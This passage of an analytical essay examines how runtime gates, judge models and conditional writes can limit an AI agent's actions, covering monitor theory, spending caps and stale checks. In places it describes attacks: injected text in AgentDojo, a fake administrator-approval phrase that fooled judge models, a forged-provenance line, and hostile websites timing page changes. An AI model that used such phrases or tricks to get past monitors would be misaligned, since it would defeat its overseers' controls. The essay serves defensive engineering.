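Such faults are hard to find by testing because the programs' steps can run in so many orders. Two programs of n steps each can interleave in (2n)!/(n!)² ways. With ten steps each, that is 184,756 orderings, and with twenty it is about 138 billion. Running a test a thousand times mostly repeats the few orderings that the computer's usual speed produces. GE's engineers reproduced the alarm failure about eight weeks after the blackout, and only by adding delays to the code. Leveson and Turner report that Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration drew a similar lesson from the Therac-25. He concluded that testing was unlikely to find every error that required an operator to act at a precise moment, so the design had to prevent a catastrophe when one occurred.

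The protections in these systems also depended on the same records as the things they protected. The Therac-25's treatment and safety programs ran on one computer and communicated through shared variables. When one program tested a variable and then set it, another could run between the two steps. A second copy of a guard adds little protection against a bad record that both copies use. FirstEnergy's backup server inherited the stalled alarm program from the server it replaced. AWS ran its three Enactors in separate locations to protect against a power failure in one location, but all three wrote to the same directory, and one could delete a plan that another had just put into use.

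The Therac-20's circuits monitored the beam's scanning directly instead of relying on information from the program, which might be wrong. After the Yakima accident, AECL added a similar protection to the Therac-25, a circuit that shut the beam off after a single pulse above a fixed limit. The old software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds.

Hidden failures are harder to contain. FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms, and the Tyler operator's display showed a dose that was far too low. AWS's customers noticed its failure within moments, although the overwriting itself looked like any other update. The outage also affected AWS's customer support site, which AWS had designed to bypass an account-checking service if that service failed to respond. The service did respond during the outage, but with invalid answers, so the site locked out legitimate customers.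 A gate therefore needs a rule for wrong answers as well as for timeouts.

### What a language model changes

None of these faults needed a model, but a model makes some of their causes more common. The effect of delay is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an event relevant to a check, such as another payment, happens at random, once a minute on average. The chance of at least one such event between the check and the action is 1 − e^(−w/60), where w is the gap in seconds. For a gap of 5 milliseconds, which is typical of a race inside one program, the chance is about 1 in 12,000. For a gap of 5 seconds, which a model might take to write its next reply, it is 8 percent. If the action waits 5 minutes for a person's approval, it is over 99 percent. With gaps this long, a fault that GE's customers might meet once in a million hours could appear in an agent's first week.

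GE had to slow its software down to make the XA/21 fault appear, but an agent's delays are long enough for a tester to produce the bad ordering on purpose, by making a second purchase while the first is waiting for approval. Developers who test for races in agent software should therefore find them more easily than GE found the one in the XA/21.

A model also produces sequences of actions that the guard's programmer did not foresee. An ordinary purchasing program calls its functions in the few sequences its author wrote, but a model may check the budget, cancel an order, place two others and cancel one of those. Chicago's Therac-20 blew its fuses when new students arrived because they edited the form in ways that experienced users did not. An agent may likewise act in new ways on any day, so its owner can't assume that the sequences in last month's logs cover next month's.

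A delayed Enactor retried the same plan, so an engineer reading the logs could see that the attempts belonged together. A language model that receives an error message may instead write a new request. If a 240-euro payment appears to fail, the model may try 239.90, choose a different delivery option or split the order in two. A gate that checks for exact repeats will treat each of these as a new purchase, even if the first payment went through.

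People have made the same mistake with a misleading report of failure. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the Therac-25 stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "proceed", as the clinic's normal procedure allowed, and the same thing happened each of the four times she tried. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make the machine end treatment after such a malfunction. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. A lower limit reduces the damage a false report can cause, but the operator still relies on that report when using the remaining retries.

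### The objection that these were ordinary bugs

A programmer could reply that these accidents show only a need for better engineering, and that a properly built guard keeps its guarantee. Every fault was an ordinary bug of a kind programmers have long known how to prevent. A lock would have kept GE's two processes from writing at once. AWS could have compared the plan numbers in the same transaction that changed the directory. Changing one assignment fixed the Yakima fault. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, made a version of this argument after the blackout, telling The Register that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on robust software.

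The objection is right that the conclusion follows if all six premises hold, and that these faults have known remedies. But a programmer has to find a race before applying the remedy, and the history of the Therac-25 shows how hard that can be. AECL blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure, and claimed that the new design was at least five orders of magnitude safer. The Tyler accidents happened after that, and AECL was still working on the corrections for them when the counter fault injured the patient at Yakima. The company had also found problems with the "cursor up" key in 1985 and believed it had fixed them, but nobody knows whether they were related to the Tyler fault.

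Timing errors occur in both poorly and carefully engineered software. A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software with very little documentation, and the machine's first safety analysis left out software errors. The AWS system had transactions, a version check and independent copies of the program that applied its plans, but it still had a race condition that AWS engineers had not found. The developer of a purchasing assistant is unlikely to have examined the possible orderings of events more carefully than AWS did.

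The more reliable response was to add a limit that did not depend on finding every bug. Miller could not say with certainty that all the Therac-25's dangerous software errors were gone, but was confident that the added hardware and software protections would prevent catastrophic results. The nearest equivalent for the office is a prepaid card loaded with 500 euros each morning. If the bank declines every payment above the balance, a lost update to `spent_today`, a stale check or a rewritten retry can waste no more than the card holds. Like the circuit that cut off the beam, the card is a crude protection. It would pay a fraudulent invoice as well as one for toner, and it limits only purchases made with the card.

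Such a limit also has to stay separate from the software it backs up. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Similarly, the prepaid card would no longer limit the assistant's spending if the owner let the assistant top it up.

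## Which rules a gate can enforce

The prepaid card works because the spending cap is a number, and the bank can check each payment against it. The owner also wants a receipt for every payment and wants the assistant never to reveal to a supplier how much the office is prepared to spend. A gate can enforce the cap exactly, but it can't make receipts arrive. It can keep the budget secret only by blocking many harmless emails or by relying on a judge model, which sometimes errs. The first of the six premises is that the rule can be written as a check on the data the guard reads, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely which rules qualify.

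### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treated a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, in which a program that finishes simply repeats its last state. A property is a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. They defined two kinds:

- **Safety property:** if a run breaks the property, some finite beginning of that run already has no acceptable continuation.
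- **Liveness property:** every finite beginning has at least one acceptable continuation.

Informally, a safety property forbids something bad, and a liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. The cap is a safety property. If the day's payments reach 520 euros, the violation happened at a specific time, and nothing later can undo it. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a liveness property. If the receipt for Monday's toner hasn't come by Friday, it may still come on Saturday, so no finite log can prove a violation. The software newsletter Computer Things describes liveness properties as much less common than safety properties but often core business requirements.

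Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The instruction "buy toner without going over the cap" combines the safety property that the total never passes 500 euros with the liveness property that a toner purchase eventually happens. A gate can enforce the cap, but the purchase depends on the model because blocking other actions doesn't make it happen.

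### Monitors that can only stop a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes mechanisms that check a program's steps as it runs and stop it when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and reference monitors belong to this class. The paper proves that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that, once broken, cannot be satisfied by any later steps. A monitor's decision can depend only on the steps taken so far in a single run, and it must stop a bad run after a finite number of steps. Stopping the run also rules out every way it could have continued, so the monitor enforces a rule exactly only if none of those continuations would have satisfied it.

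In one of Schneider's examples, once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except delivering the service. But the seller can still do nothing, leaving the customer without the service. Guaranteed delivery is not a safety property, so the monitor can't enforce it.

A monitor cannot enforce secrecy either, but for a different reason. Suppose the assistant writes to a supplier, "We would like your mid-range printer." Whether this reveals the budget depends on what the assistant would have written if the budget had been different. If it would have asked for the same printer anyway, the supplier learns nothing about the budget. Checking this requires comparing several possible runs, and the monitor can observe only the actual one.

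The monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider describes one that forbids sending any message after the program has read a file, and enforcing it takes a single bit of memory. An assistant under this rule can't leak the budget file, but it also can't email an order for toner once it has opened that file. The rule works only if "send" covers every way of sending, and Schneider warned that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". If the owner forgets that the assistant can put text into a calendar invitation, for example, the assistant can still leak the file that way.

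Such a monitor can't enforce even some safety properties. If the owner demands a receipt within three days, a violation occurs at a definite moment, the end of the third day. But the monitor can only stop the program, which won't stop time from passing or bring the receipt any sooner. Schneider made this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. Basin et al. (2012) later refined Schneider's setting, and Ray credits them with separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

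### Monitors that hold actions back

Ending the program is a crude remedy. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors, called edit automata, that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. An edit automaton can hold an action in a buffer while the program continues as if the action had happened, then release it once the whole sequence is acceptable. Databases similarly hold back a group of changes until all of them are ready.

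A monitor that can withhold actions and release them later can enforce some liveness properties. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, every run that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. The monitor withholds every action until the program requests the audit, then releases them all. If the program never requests it, no action takes effect, so the rule still holds. In general, edit automata can enforce what they call renewal properties, under which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. These include every safety property and some liveness properties.

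The technique works only if the monitor can simulate an action before deciding whether to allow it. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it. The recipient can't reply until the email has arrived. The same applies to any other effect, since the tool can't withdraw it.

Ray turns this into a short proof using the rule that a confirmation must follow every payment. If the gate blocks the agent's first payment, it may be stopping an agent that would have gone on to confirm, which breaks transparency (the requirement to let acceptable runs through unchanged). If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and the gate can't take the payment back. So no gate can enforce the rule. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the agent proposed the confirmation and then release both, but only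 if the payment can wait. If the confirmation is a receipt that the supplier sends after being paid, the automaton would wait forever.

An owner can often replace such a rule with a safety property that addresses most of the concern. For example, the gate could refuse any new payment while an earlier one has no receipt. At most one payment would then be unconfirmed, though its receipt might still never arrive. Some payment services also let a buyer reserve money and release it later, which restores some of the gate's ability to hold an action in a buffer.

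### The cap as a counter

According to the main theorem in Ray's paper, a deterministic gate over irreversible actions can enforce a rule without ever blocking an acceptable run if and only if two conditions hold. The rule must be a safety property, and the gate's memory must be able to recognise which finite sequences of actions are still acceptable. This memory consists of a fixed number of internal states, a few slots for remembered values (such as the logged-in user's name), and counters, including a separate one for each supplier or day if necessary.

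The first half of the proof shows how a gate can enforce a safety property. The gate tracks the run's current state, works out which state the proposed action would lead to, and blocks the action if that state is forbidden. The second half shows that a gate can't enforce any other kind of rule. If a rule isn't a safety property, some endless run breaks it even though the run could, at every step, still have continued in a way that satisfied the rule. The gate has to allow each action because an acceptable run could begin the same way, so it ends up allowing the whole run. Ray extends this argument to gates that make random choices, which can't enforce any additional rules. Letting the gate replace a proposed action with a safer one doesn't extend what it can enforce either, although it can make blocking less disruptive.

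The 500-euro cap meets both conditions. A counter s starts each day at zero, and the gate allows a payment of v euros if s + v ≤ 500:

| Proposed payment | s before | s + v | Verdict | s after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0 | 240 | allow | 240 |
| 180 | 240 | 420 | allow | 420 |
| 100 | 420 | 520 | block | 420 |
| 80 | 420 | 500 | allow | 500 |
| 1 | 500 | 501 | block | 500 |

A blocked payment has no effect, so the gate doesn't add it to the counter. In Ray's own example, the cap applies to each recipient separately, so the gate keeps a separate counter for each recipient on each day. Each new day's counters start at zero, so no program has to reset anything at midnight.

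The arithmetic assumes that payments are never negative. If the payment tool accepted an amount of −300, the gate would allow it and lower the counter, making room for another 300 euros of purchases. Ray's version accepts only amounts of zero or more, but the pseudocode for the purchasing assistant omits this condition.

Ray states the theorem relative to an oracle, an idealised source that always gives true answers to a fixed list of questions. A look-up in a well-kept list comes close to this for "is this supplier on the approved list?", but no such source exists for "does this email contain personal data?" Ray proves nothing about people who answer approval requests. The theorem applies to a person only if they never approve an action that breaks the rule.

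### Checking a rule set before using it

Real rule sets are longer than the purchasing assistant's. *Tether* (2026) describes an agent policy with 24 rules and many lists of permitted items and exempt file paths, and calls writing such a policy tedious and error-prone. One basic check is whether a rule set can ever block anything. If a typo has made a rule's condition impossible to meet, the gate will still pass every test on harmless actions, even though it won't stop any harmful ones.

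Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every possible rule set once rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. The proof relies on a very simple imaginary computer, the two-counter machine, whose programs contain only these instructions:

```
add 1 to a counter, then go to line n
if a counter is 0, go to line n; otherwise subtract 1 and go to line m
halt
```

This simple machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, and no general method can determine whether a program running on it will ever halt. Ray builds a rule set that imitates the machine. The gate's memory holds the two counters and the current line, each action by the agent advances the imitation by one instruction, and the gate blocks when it reaches "halt". The gate can therefore block something if and only if the imitated program halts. No program can tell in advance, for every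 rule set, whether the gate will ever block, because such a program would also solve the halting problem.

The gate is still easy to run, since each step takes one addition or comparison, but analyzing it in advance is impossible in general. This result assumes counters with no upper limit. Real counters have a limit, so a checking program could in principle try every combination of values, but two 64-bit counters have about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, too many to try in practice.

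An office could end up with such counters unintentionally. The remaining budget falls with each purchase and rises with each refund, and the number of toner cartridges in stock also goes up and down. Many rule sets that use both counters would still be easy to analyse. The theorem rules out only a single checker that can handle every such rule set.

Ray identifies a restricted group of rules for which a checker always gives an answer, though it may take a long time. Counters may only rise. Each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. A rule about each supplier may use only that supplier's counters. Every value above the cap therefore has the same consequences, so a cap of 500 whole euros needs 502 cases, one for each number from 0 to 500 and one for anything higher. Because suppliers don't affect one another's counters, the checker needs to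 track only one supplier.

Rules in the restricted group can't compare counters with each other, because comparing two rising counters can have the same effect as checking one that falls. For example, if one counts cartridges bought and the other counts cartridges used, comparing them shows whether the shelf is empty. The group still includes spending caps, rate limits, "log in before opening records" and "send nothing after the user withdraws permission". To keep a rule set within this group, an owner can cap total payments and ignore refunds, though the gate will then sometimes block a purchase that a refund would have covered.

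For richer rules, a tool can search for an answer but isn't guaranteed to find one. In Tether's design, the user describes a bad state, such as a secret file having left the computer, and the tool tries to prove that no sequence of actions allowed by the policy leads there. A language model writes the proof and Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies it, so a mistake by the model can waste time but can't produce a false guarantee. The tool can also search, up to a set limit, for a sequence of allowed actions that does reach the bad state. If it finds neither a proof nor such a sequence, the user still doesn't know whether the policy prevents the bad state.

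A proof of this kind covers only the bad state the user described, as they described it. Letting a model translate ordinary English into formal rules is currently risky. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A mistranslated rule can still be valid code, in which case the gate will enforce it as written.

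### Questions of meaning

The assistant's owner may want a rule that no email to an outsider contains personal data. A counter can't check this, so the gate has to rely on a judge. Anthropic's Claude Code already has such a gate in its auto mode, where a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions.

A judge typically scores each proposal for how likely it is to break the rule, and the gate blocks proposals that score at or above a threshold. If the scores are repeatable and the threshold is fixed, the verdicts are repeatable too, including the wrong ones. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (violations that the gate allows) but increases false blocks (harmless actions that it stops), so the owner has to balance the two.

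A standard method for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the miss rate is to collect n examples of violations, score them with the judge, and set the threshold at the lowest score. If the next violation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The chance that it falls below every example, and so gets past the gate, is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). Setting the threshold at the kth-lowest score instead raises this limit to k/(n + 1).

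Ray applied the method to 23 judges, using 97 ordinary requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a test suite in which text planted by attackers tries to hijack an agent. Half of the attackers' goals, 17 or 18 examples, were used to set the threshold. With a target of at most 5 percent misses, the method set all 23 gates to block everything. The cause was the small number of examples, not the quality of the judges. With 17 examples, the lowest threshold that allows anything can guarantee only that the miss rate is at most 1/18, or 5.6 percent. A guarantee of 5 percent requires at least 19 examples.

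With a target miss rate of 10 percent, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed 1 percent of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 78 percent of the ordinary requests. The threshold had to sit at the lowest score among the attackers' goals, and some of those goals read just like ordinary requests. On an easier set of 60 tool calls, with the same target, a judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6.4 percent of violations and blocked only 3 percent of harmless calls. A judge with half a billion parameters blocked everything on that set too. The share of harmless requests blocked at a given miss rate therefore depends heavily on the judge and on how much the violations look like normal work, so a company can't rely on a figure from someone else's test.

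A 5 percent miss rate also falls far short of enforcement. If an agent proposes 20 violations and each has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. Keeping the risk for the whole run to 5 percent by limiting the risk at each step would require a miss rate of 0.25 percent, for which the method needs at least 399 examples of violations. Ray shows that calibrating on whole runs avoids this stricter requirement, but the owner then has to collect whole runs that resemble future ones. These calculations also assume that blocking an action doesn't change what the agent proposes next, although it can.

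The guarantee no longer holds if somebody writes text to fool the judge. Ray added a 16-token phrase to each of the 35 attacker goals, saying that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rate clearly rose for 8 of the 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 23 to 80 percent. Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 29 to 14 percent, though with so few examples that could be chance. The phrase would not affect a spending cap, because the cap doesn't take that text as input.

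### Text filters and what the text does

Filters avoid the judge's variability by matching fixed patterns, but they check only the text of an action, and its effect can depend on things that aren't in the text. This matters most for shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use to control a computer. GitHub warns in the documentation for its command-line agent that a shell command can do anything the user's account can do, including installing packages and deleting files.

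A command's effect depends on the folder it runs in, on settings files and on values stored earlier. A request for a project's status seems only to read data. Joshi notes that if someone else prepared the project folder, its settings can make the same command start a program that person chose. A filter that approves the command by its wording would approve it there too.

Joshi recommends that the harness read each command twice, because a single reading can't be both exact enough for approval and broad enough for refusal. The harness uses a strict reading to decide what to run without asking, and approves a command only if that reading accounts for every character exactly as the shell would. It uses a broad reading to decide what to refuse, and errs towards treating commands as dangerous. A person decides on commands that are neither approved nor refused. This standard is demanding, and Joshi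 reports that their own harness doesn't meet it. It also produces more approval requests for odd but harmless commands, which might teach people to click "yes" without looking.

According to lecture slides from UT Austin, blocking commands by matching their text guards against accidents, and rules on tool calls don't constrain the processes those calls start. To control those processes, a developer needs a check closer to where they take effect. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code distinguishes the agent's permission rules, which Claude Code evaluates before a tool runs, from a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files a running command can reach. These limits hold whatever the command does. They apply to shell commands and the programs they start, but not to Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool, which still needs permission rules.

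Many sandbox rules protect a file's location rather than the file itself, so a command that can move the file can then read it somewhere else. Joshi therefore requires such a sandbox to also block renaming the file or any folder above it.

Patterns can also go wrong in harmless ways. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) used keywords to find approvals in recorded agent runs. The keyword "ack" also matched the names of unrelated tools for the chat program Slack. A live gate using this keyword could have treated an ordinary chat action as permission to go ahead.

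### How much fixed rules can cover

Ray recommends using an exact gate for every rule that a program can check and a judge only for the others. An exact gate needs no examples of violations. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small checks on a tool's arguments and the state of a database can also raise the number of tasks an agent completes, by blocking wrong changes that would silently corrupt the data and make the task impossible to finish.

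But exact gates need the right data. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. They replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the rules flagged 70.1 percent of successful attacks but also 29.3 percent of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4 percent of the attacks and 79.2 percent of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rule against transfers without approval flagged every transfer. The same rules would be much more likely to tell attacks from harmless runs in a live harness that records who approved what.

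Rules that used more of the history discriminated better, but attackers could forge what those rules relied on. One planted line defeated a simple check on the source of information in 94 to 99 percent of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Accepting the information only if it came from the look-up that should have produced it closed this gap with no loss of detections.

A more serious objection from critics of fixed rules is that the worst harms can't be written as rules at all. A lie that persuades a customer to sign, a ruinous clause in a contract or a hidden flaw in a program may involve only permitted actions, because the harm is in the content. Kekatos and colleagues say their kind of monitoring can't decide rules about the meaning of free text. Ray's experiments show that even a judge model may need more than the text of an action. In one experiment, the two cases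 in each pair had the same tool call and instructions, and differed only in whether the instructions came from the user or from an untrusted source. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case the higher score in 116 of 123 pairs, while one with 3 billion gave both cases the same score in 108.

The objection is right that a fixed rule can't recognise these harms, but a rule can limit a harm without recognising it. Schneider observed that a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the looser one it implies. The cap and the prepaid card both limit the loss from a fraudulent invoice this way. This works when damage adds up in countable units. It works badly for secrets, because one email can reveal the whole budget, so a limit of ten emails a day wouldn't reduce the loss. For such harms, the owner can either close the channel, for instance by letting the assistant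 send only fixed order forms to approved addresses, or keep it open and accept the judge's errors.

An owner can also put a judge behind the cap to look for fraudulent invoices. Schneider showed that monitors working in tandem enforce all their policies, so a mistake by the judge might delay the toner but could not take spending past 500 euros. This holds only if the judge can add blocks but not remove them. If its approval can override the cap, the owner can at best rely on the judge's miss rate.

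## Checks that are out of date when the action runs

Ray proves that a gate can enforce the 500-euro cap exactly, assuming that the gate has a correct record of every past payment and that nothing happens between the verdict and the payment. In real software, there is a gap between the two. If another program changes something relevant during that gap, the second assumption fails, because the action takes effect in a different state from the one the gate checked.

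### What makes a check stale

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the fault for agents that operate web pages. Write s_c for the state of the page when the agent reads it (the time of check) and s_u for its state when the agent acts (the time of use). Bind(a, s) is whatever the action a refers to in state s, such as the button at a certain point on the screen or the price behind a "Buy" button. The check is stale if

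s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

A web page can change after an agent chooses an action, giving the same action a different target or meaning by the time it runs. On the Forbes home page, for example, an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area a reader would click. An agent that chose its click before the advertisement appeared may open the advertisement instead of the article.

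A payment that breaks the cap still goes to the same supplier, but the rule no longer permits it. Let P(a, s) be true when the rule permits action a in state s. A gate's check is stale if P(a, s_c) is true at the time of the check but P(a, s_u) is false when the action runs. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, use a test of this kind to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. In one of their examples, an agent has read that a copy of some data passed validation and is about to put that copy into use. If the copy fails validation in the meantime, using it would break the rule. If somebody instead updates an audit number in the same record, the copy is still fit to use. A guard that blocks after any change would stop the agent in both cases.

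### Two payments of 300 euros

Suppose two copies of the purchasing assistant each propose a payment of 300 euros on a morning when the office has spent nothing. A person approves both, so only the cap can stop the payments.

```
A reads spent_today                   0
B reads spent_today                   0
A checks 0 + 300 <= 500               allow
B checks 0 + 300 <= 500               allow
A pays 300                            300 has left the account
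B pays 300                            600 has left the account
A adds 300 to spent_today             300
B adds 300 to spent_today             600
```

The counter ends on the correct figure, so this is a different fault from the lost update that left an earlier counter at 130 instead of 180. A programmer who made each addition safe would still see 600 euros leave the account, because both checks finished before either addition began. The check itself has to claim the money:

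```
reserve(amount), as one indivisible step:
    if spent + reserved + amount > 500:
        block
    reserved = reserved + amount

then pay(supplier, amount)

then, as one indivisible step:
    payment succeeded:   move amount from reserved to spent
    payment refused:     subtract amount from reserved
    outcome unknown:     leave the reservation in place
```

The step is indivisible, meaning that no other program can read or change these numbers until it finishes. After Copy A reserves 300 euros, Copy B's check blocks the action because 0 + 300 + 300 is more than 500.

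This works for any number of copies. Only `reserve` can raise the total of `spent` and `reserved`, and never above 500. Every payment is counted in that total before it starts, so the total, which is the recorded figure R, is always at least as large as the real spending S. This holds only if every payment goes through `reserve` and each reservation is used for only one payment.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, tested this race on a database. Many clients sent 256 transfers against a budget with room for 50. On average, about 79 went through with a plain check followed by a payment, and about 81 with Cedar, a separate policy engine. Cedar applied its rule correctly each time, but to a spending total that the calling program had looked up earlier. When the check and the transfer shared one transaction, or when the check reserved the money, exactly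 50 went through. In a smaller version, two transfers came from different accounts and conflicted only through the team's shared budget, so a lock on each account would not have helped.

The same race occurs in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues cases of agents overspending on model use and documents this race in 11 incidents. In a test with helper agents that shared one budget, the version without a lock overspent in all 30 runs, while a properly locked counter never overspent. Khan also offers a version for the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that tries to spend the same part of a budget twice. This check enforces the cap no better than a correct lock does, but a programmer can't leave it out by accident.

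Reserving money is harder when nobody knows the price in advance. The cost of a model's reply depends on its length, so Khan's software has to reserve enough for a long one, by default four to six times the actual cost. A more exact estimate adds one to two seconds to each request. A toner order has a fixed price, so the assistant's owner can reserve the exact amount.

Splitting the budget avoids the shared counter. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, an agent that hands work to a helper gives it an allowance and deducts that amount from its own budget, so no two agents hold the same money. An early version accepted negative allowances, which let an agent increase its own budget by granting one. The developers fixed this in the next version. Splitting can also block a purchase that the total budget would cover. Two helpers with 250 euros each can't make a 300-euro purchase,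 even if neither has spent anything.

### How often agents act on old information

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for stale checks in everyday tasks such as banking, travel booking and handling email. They examined by hand the correct sequence of calls for each of the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, one call reads something and a later call relies on it not having changed. These are tasks where a fault could occur, whether or not anything actually changed between the calls.

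Of three remedies tested with GPT-4o, the first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later, and reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Another, a monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools, found 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's own solutions and 14 percent in the agent's plans. The monitor used only the tools' descriptions, but whether a pair is risky often depends on the task.

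Fused tools shortened the gap more, cutting the average from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. A fused tool performs the check and the action in one call, so the model doesn't write a reply in between. But a developer has to know in advance which tools to join, and the model can't use its judgement between the two steps. The fused tool also still makes two requests, and another program can act between them.

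With all three remedies in place, the share of runs with a stale-check flaw fell from 12 to 8 percent. If Lilienthal and Hong ran each task once, the number of runs with the flaw fell from roughly eight to five, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

Jiang and colleagues tested 10 open-source browser agents on 14 cases in which the page changes, nine on pages they had built and five on real websites. Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three failed nine and passed the five in which buttons or advertisements moved. Those three select a button by its identity in the page's code, while most of the others click at a position on the screen.

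An agent that knows which button to click can still fail if the value behind the button changes before it clicks. In one case, agents were told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The price was $500 when they looked and $700 when they clicked, and all 10 agents bought the ticket. All 10 also failed when a one-time password expired before they could submit it. The server rejected the password and asked for a new one, but an agent that always takes too long will submit the new one too late as well.

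The researchers then tried to repair one of the agents that had failed every test, a sample program from OpenAI. They ran each case 10 times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. All 14 cases still failed after they added a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions. The warning doesn't give the model a newer view of the page. Next they had the browser log every relevant change to the page while the model was planning. Just before each click, their program read the log and, if it contained anything, cancelled the click and alerted the user. With this check, which took less than 0.05 seconds, none of the 14 cases failed.

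The check brings a large improvement with very little overhead, although this result comes from one agent and 140 runs. The check may also raise many needless alerts, because ordinary pages constantly refresh their advertisements and other small parts.

### Why a shorter gap is not a guarantee

Reading the log and clicking are still separate steps. Jiang and colleagues measured a gap of about 0.13 seconds between them, compared with about 10 seconds of planning before. If relevant changes arrive at random at a rate of 0.01 per second, the earlier formula gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.01w) that at least one arrives during a gap of w seconds.

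| Gap | Risk per action | Expected stale actions in 1,000 | Chance of at least one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 9.5% | 95 | almost certain |
| 0.13 seconds | 0.13% | 1.3 | 73% |
| 0.07 seconds | 0.07% | 0.7 | 50% |

Shortening the time between the check and the action reduces mistakes, but it doesn't enforce the rule, because an agent that acts a thousand times will probably still break it at least once.

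The formula also assumes that page changes are independent of the agent's timing, but a hostile website can choose when to change its page. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't predict when the model will finish planning, which does make a single attempt unlikely to succeed. If planning takes between 5 and 15 seconds, with all durations equally likely, one well-timed change falls within the final 0.13 seconds about 1.3 percent of the time. The attack would therefore succeed against about 13 of every thousand agents that visit the page.

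Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of timing using a PostgreSQL database and changes made by a competing program. When they forced the change into the gap between a separate check and the write, 45.5 percent of all writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When the changes came at random times, at most 0.2 percent of writes were unsafe with the same check. In one of the busier settings, 66 percent of writes were unsafe without the check. A developer who tested only with random timing would have thought the check nearly perfect.

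### Conditional writes

The gap closes completely only if the system that holds the record makes the check as part of the change. A conditional write is a request to change a record if a stated condition still holds. For the cap, the condition would be:

```
set   reserved = reserved + 300
where spent + reserved + 300 <= 500
```

The database does the check and the change as one step and reports whether it made the change. Many web services, including AWS's DynamoDB, accept similar conditions. But in the 2025 outage, the AWS programs compared plan numbers only once, at the start.

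The choice of condition determines how much harmless work the guard blocks. Zheng and colleagues compared three on 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or granting someone access:

| Check | Unsafe writes, of all attempts | Actions blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check beforehand | 45.5% | 0% |
| Write only if nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Write only if this record's version number is the same | 0% | 80% |
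| Write only if the facts the rule depends on still hold | 0% | 0% |

The version number is the easiest to use because it works for any rule without the programmer having to list the facts that matter. However, any change to the record then blocks the action, so the guard stops the toner order even if someone only corrected a spelling mistake in the budget record. The harness must supply the number, not the model. When small open models wrote the expected version into their own requests, one model gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7 percent of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version, so the database accepted the write. Across three models, 4.9 percent of the writes were unsafe for this reason, compared with none when the harness supplied the number.

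A condition on the facts blocks less, but it protects only the facts it includes. The researchers tested five dangers that their conditions left out, such as an expired approval and a quota that another program had used up. The guard allowed all five in every trial. The version check stopped the three that changed the record, but it did not detect the used-up quota, which was stored in a different table. A spending cap is this kind of quota, so a payment gate that checks only the order's own record would not detect that the cap had been reached.

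Adding the other table to the condition may still not be enough. In another experiment, an agent's delete command included a check that nothing else referred to the file. When a second program was adding a reference at the same time, the database still deleted the file in 100 of 100 trials, because it checked the condition against data from before the second program had saved its work. The deletions stopped once both programs had to take the same lock first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds. Every program that can affect the rule has to take that lock. Similarly, if the office manager also buys things with the company card, those purchases have to go through `reserve` too.

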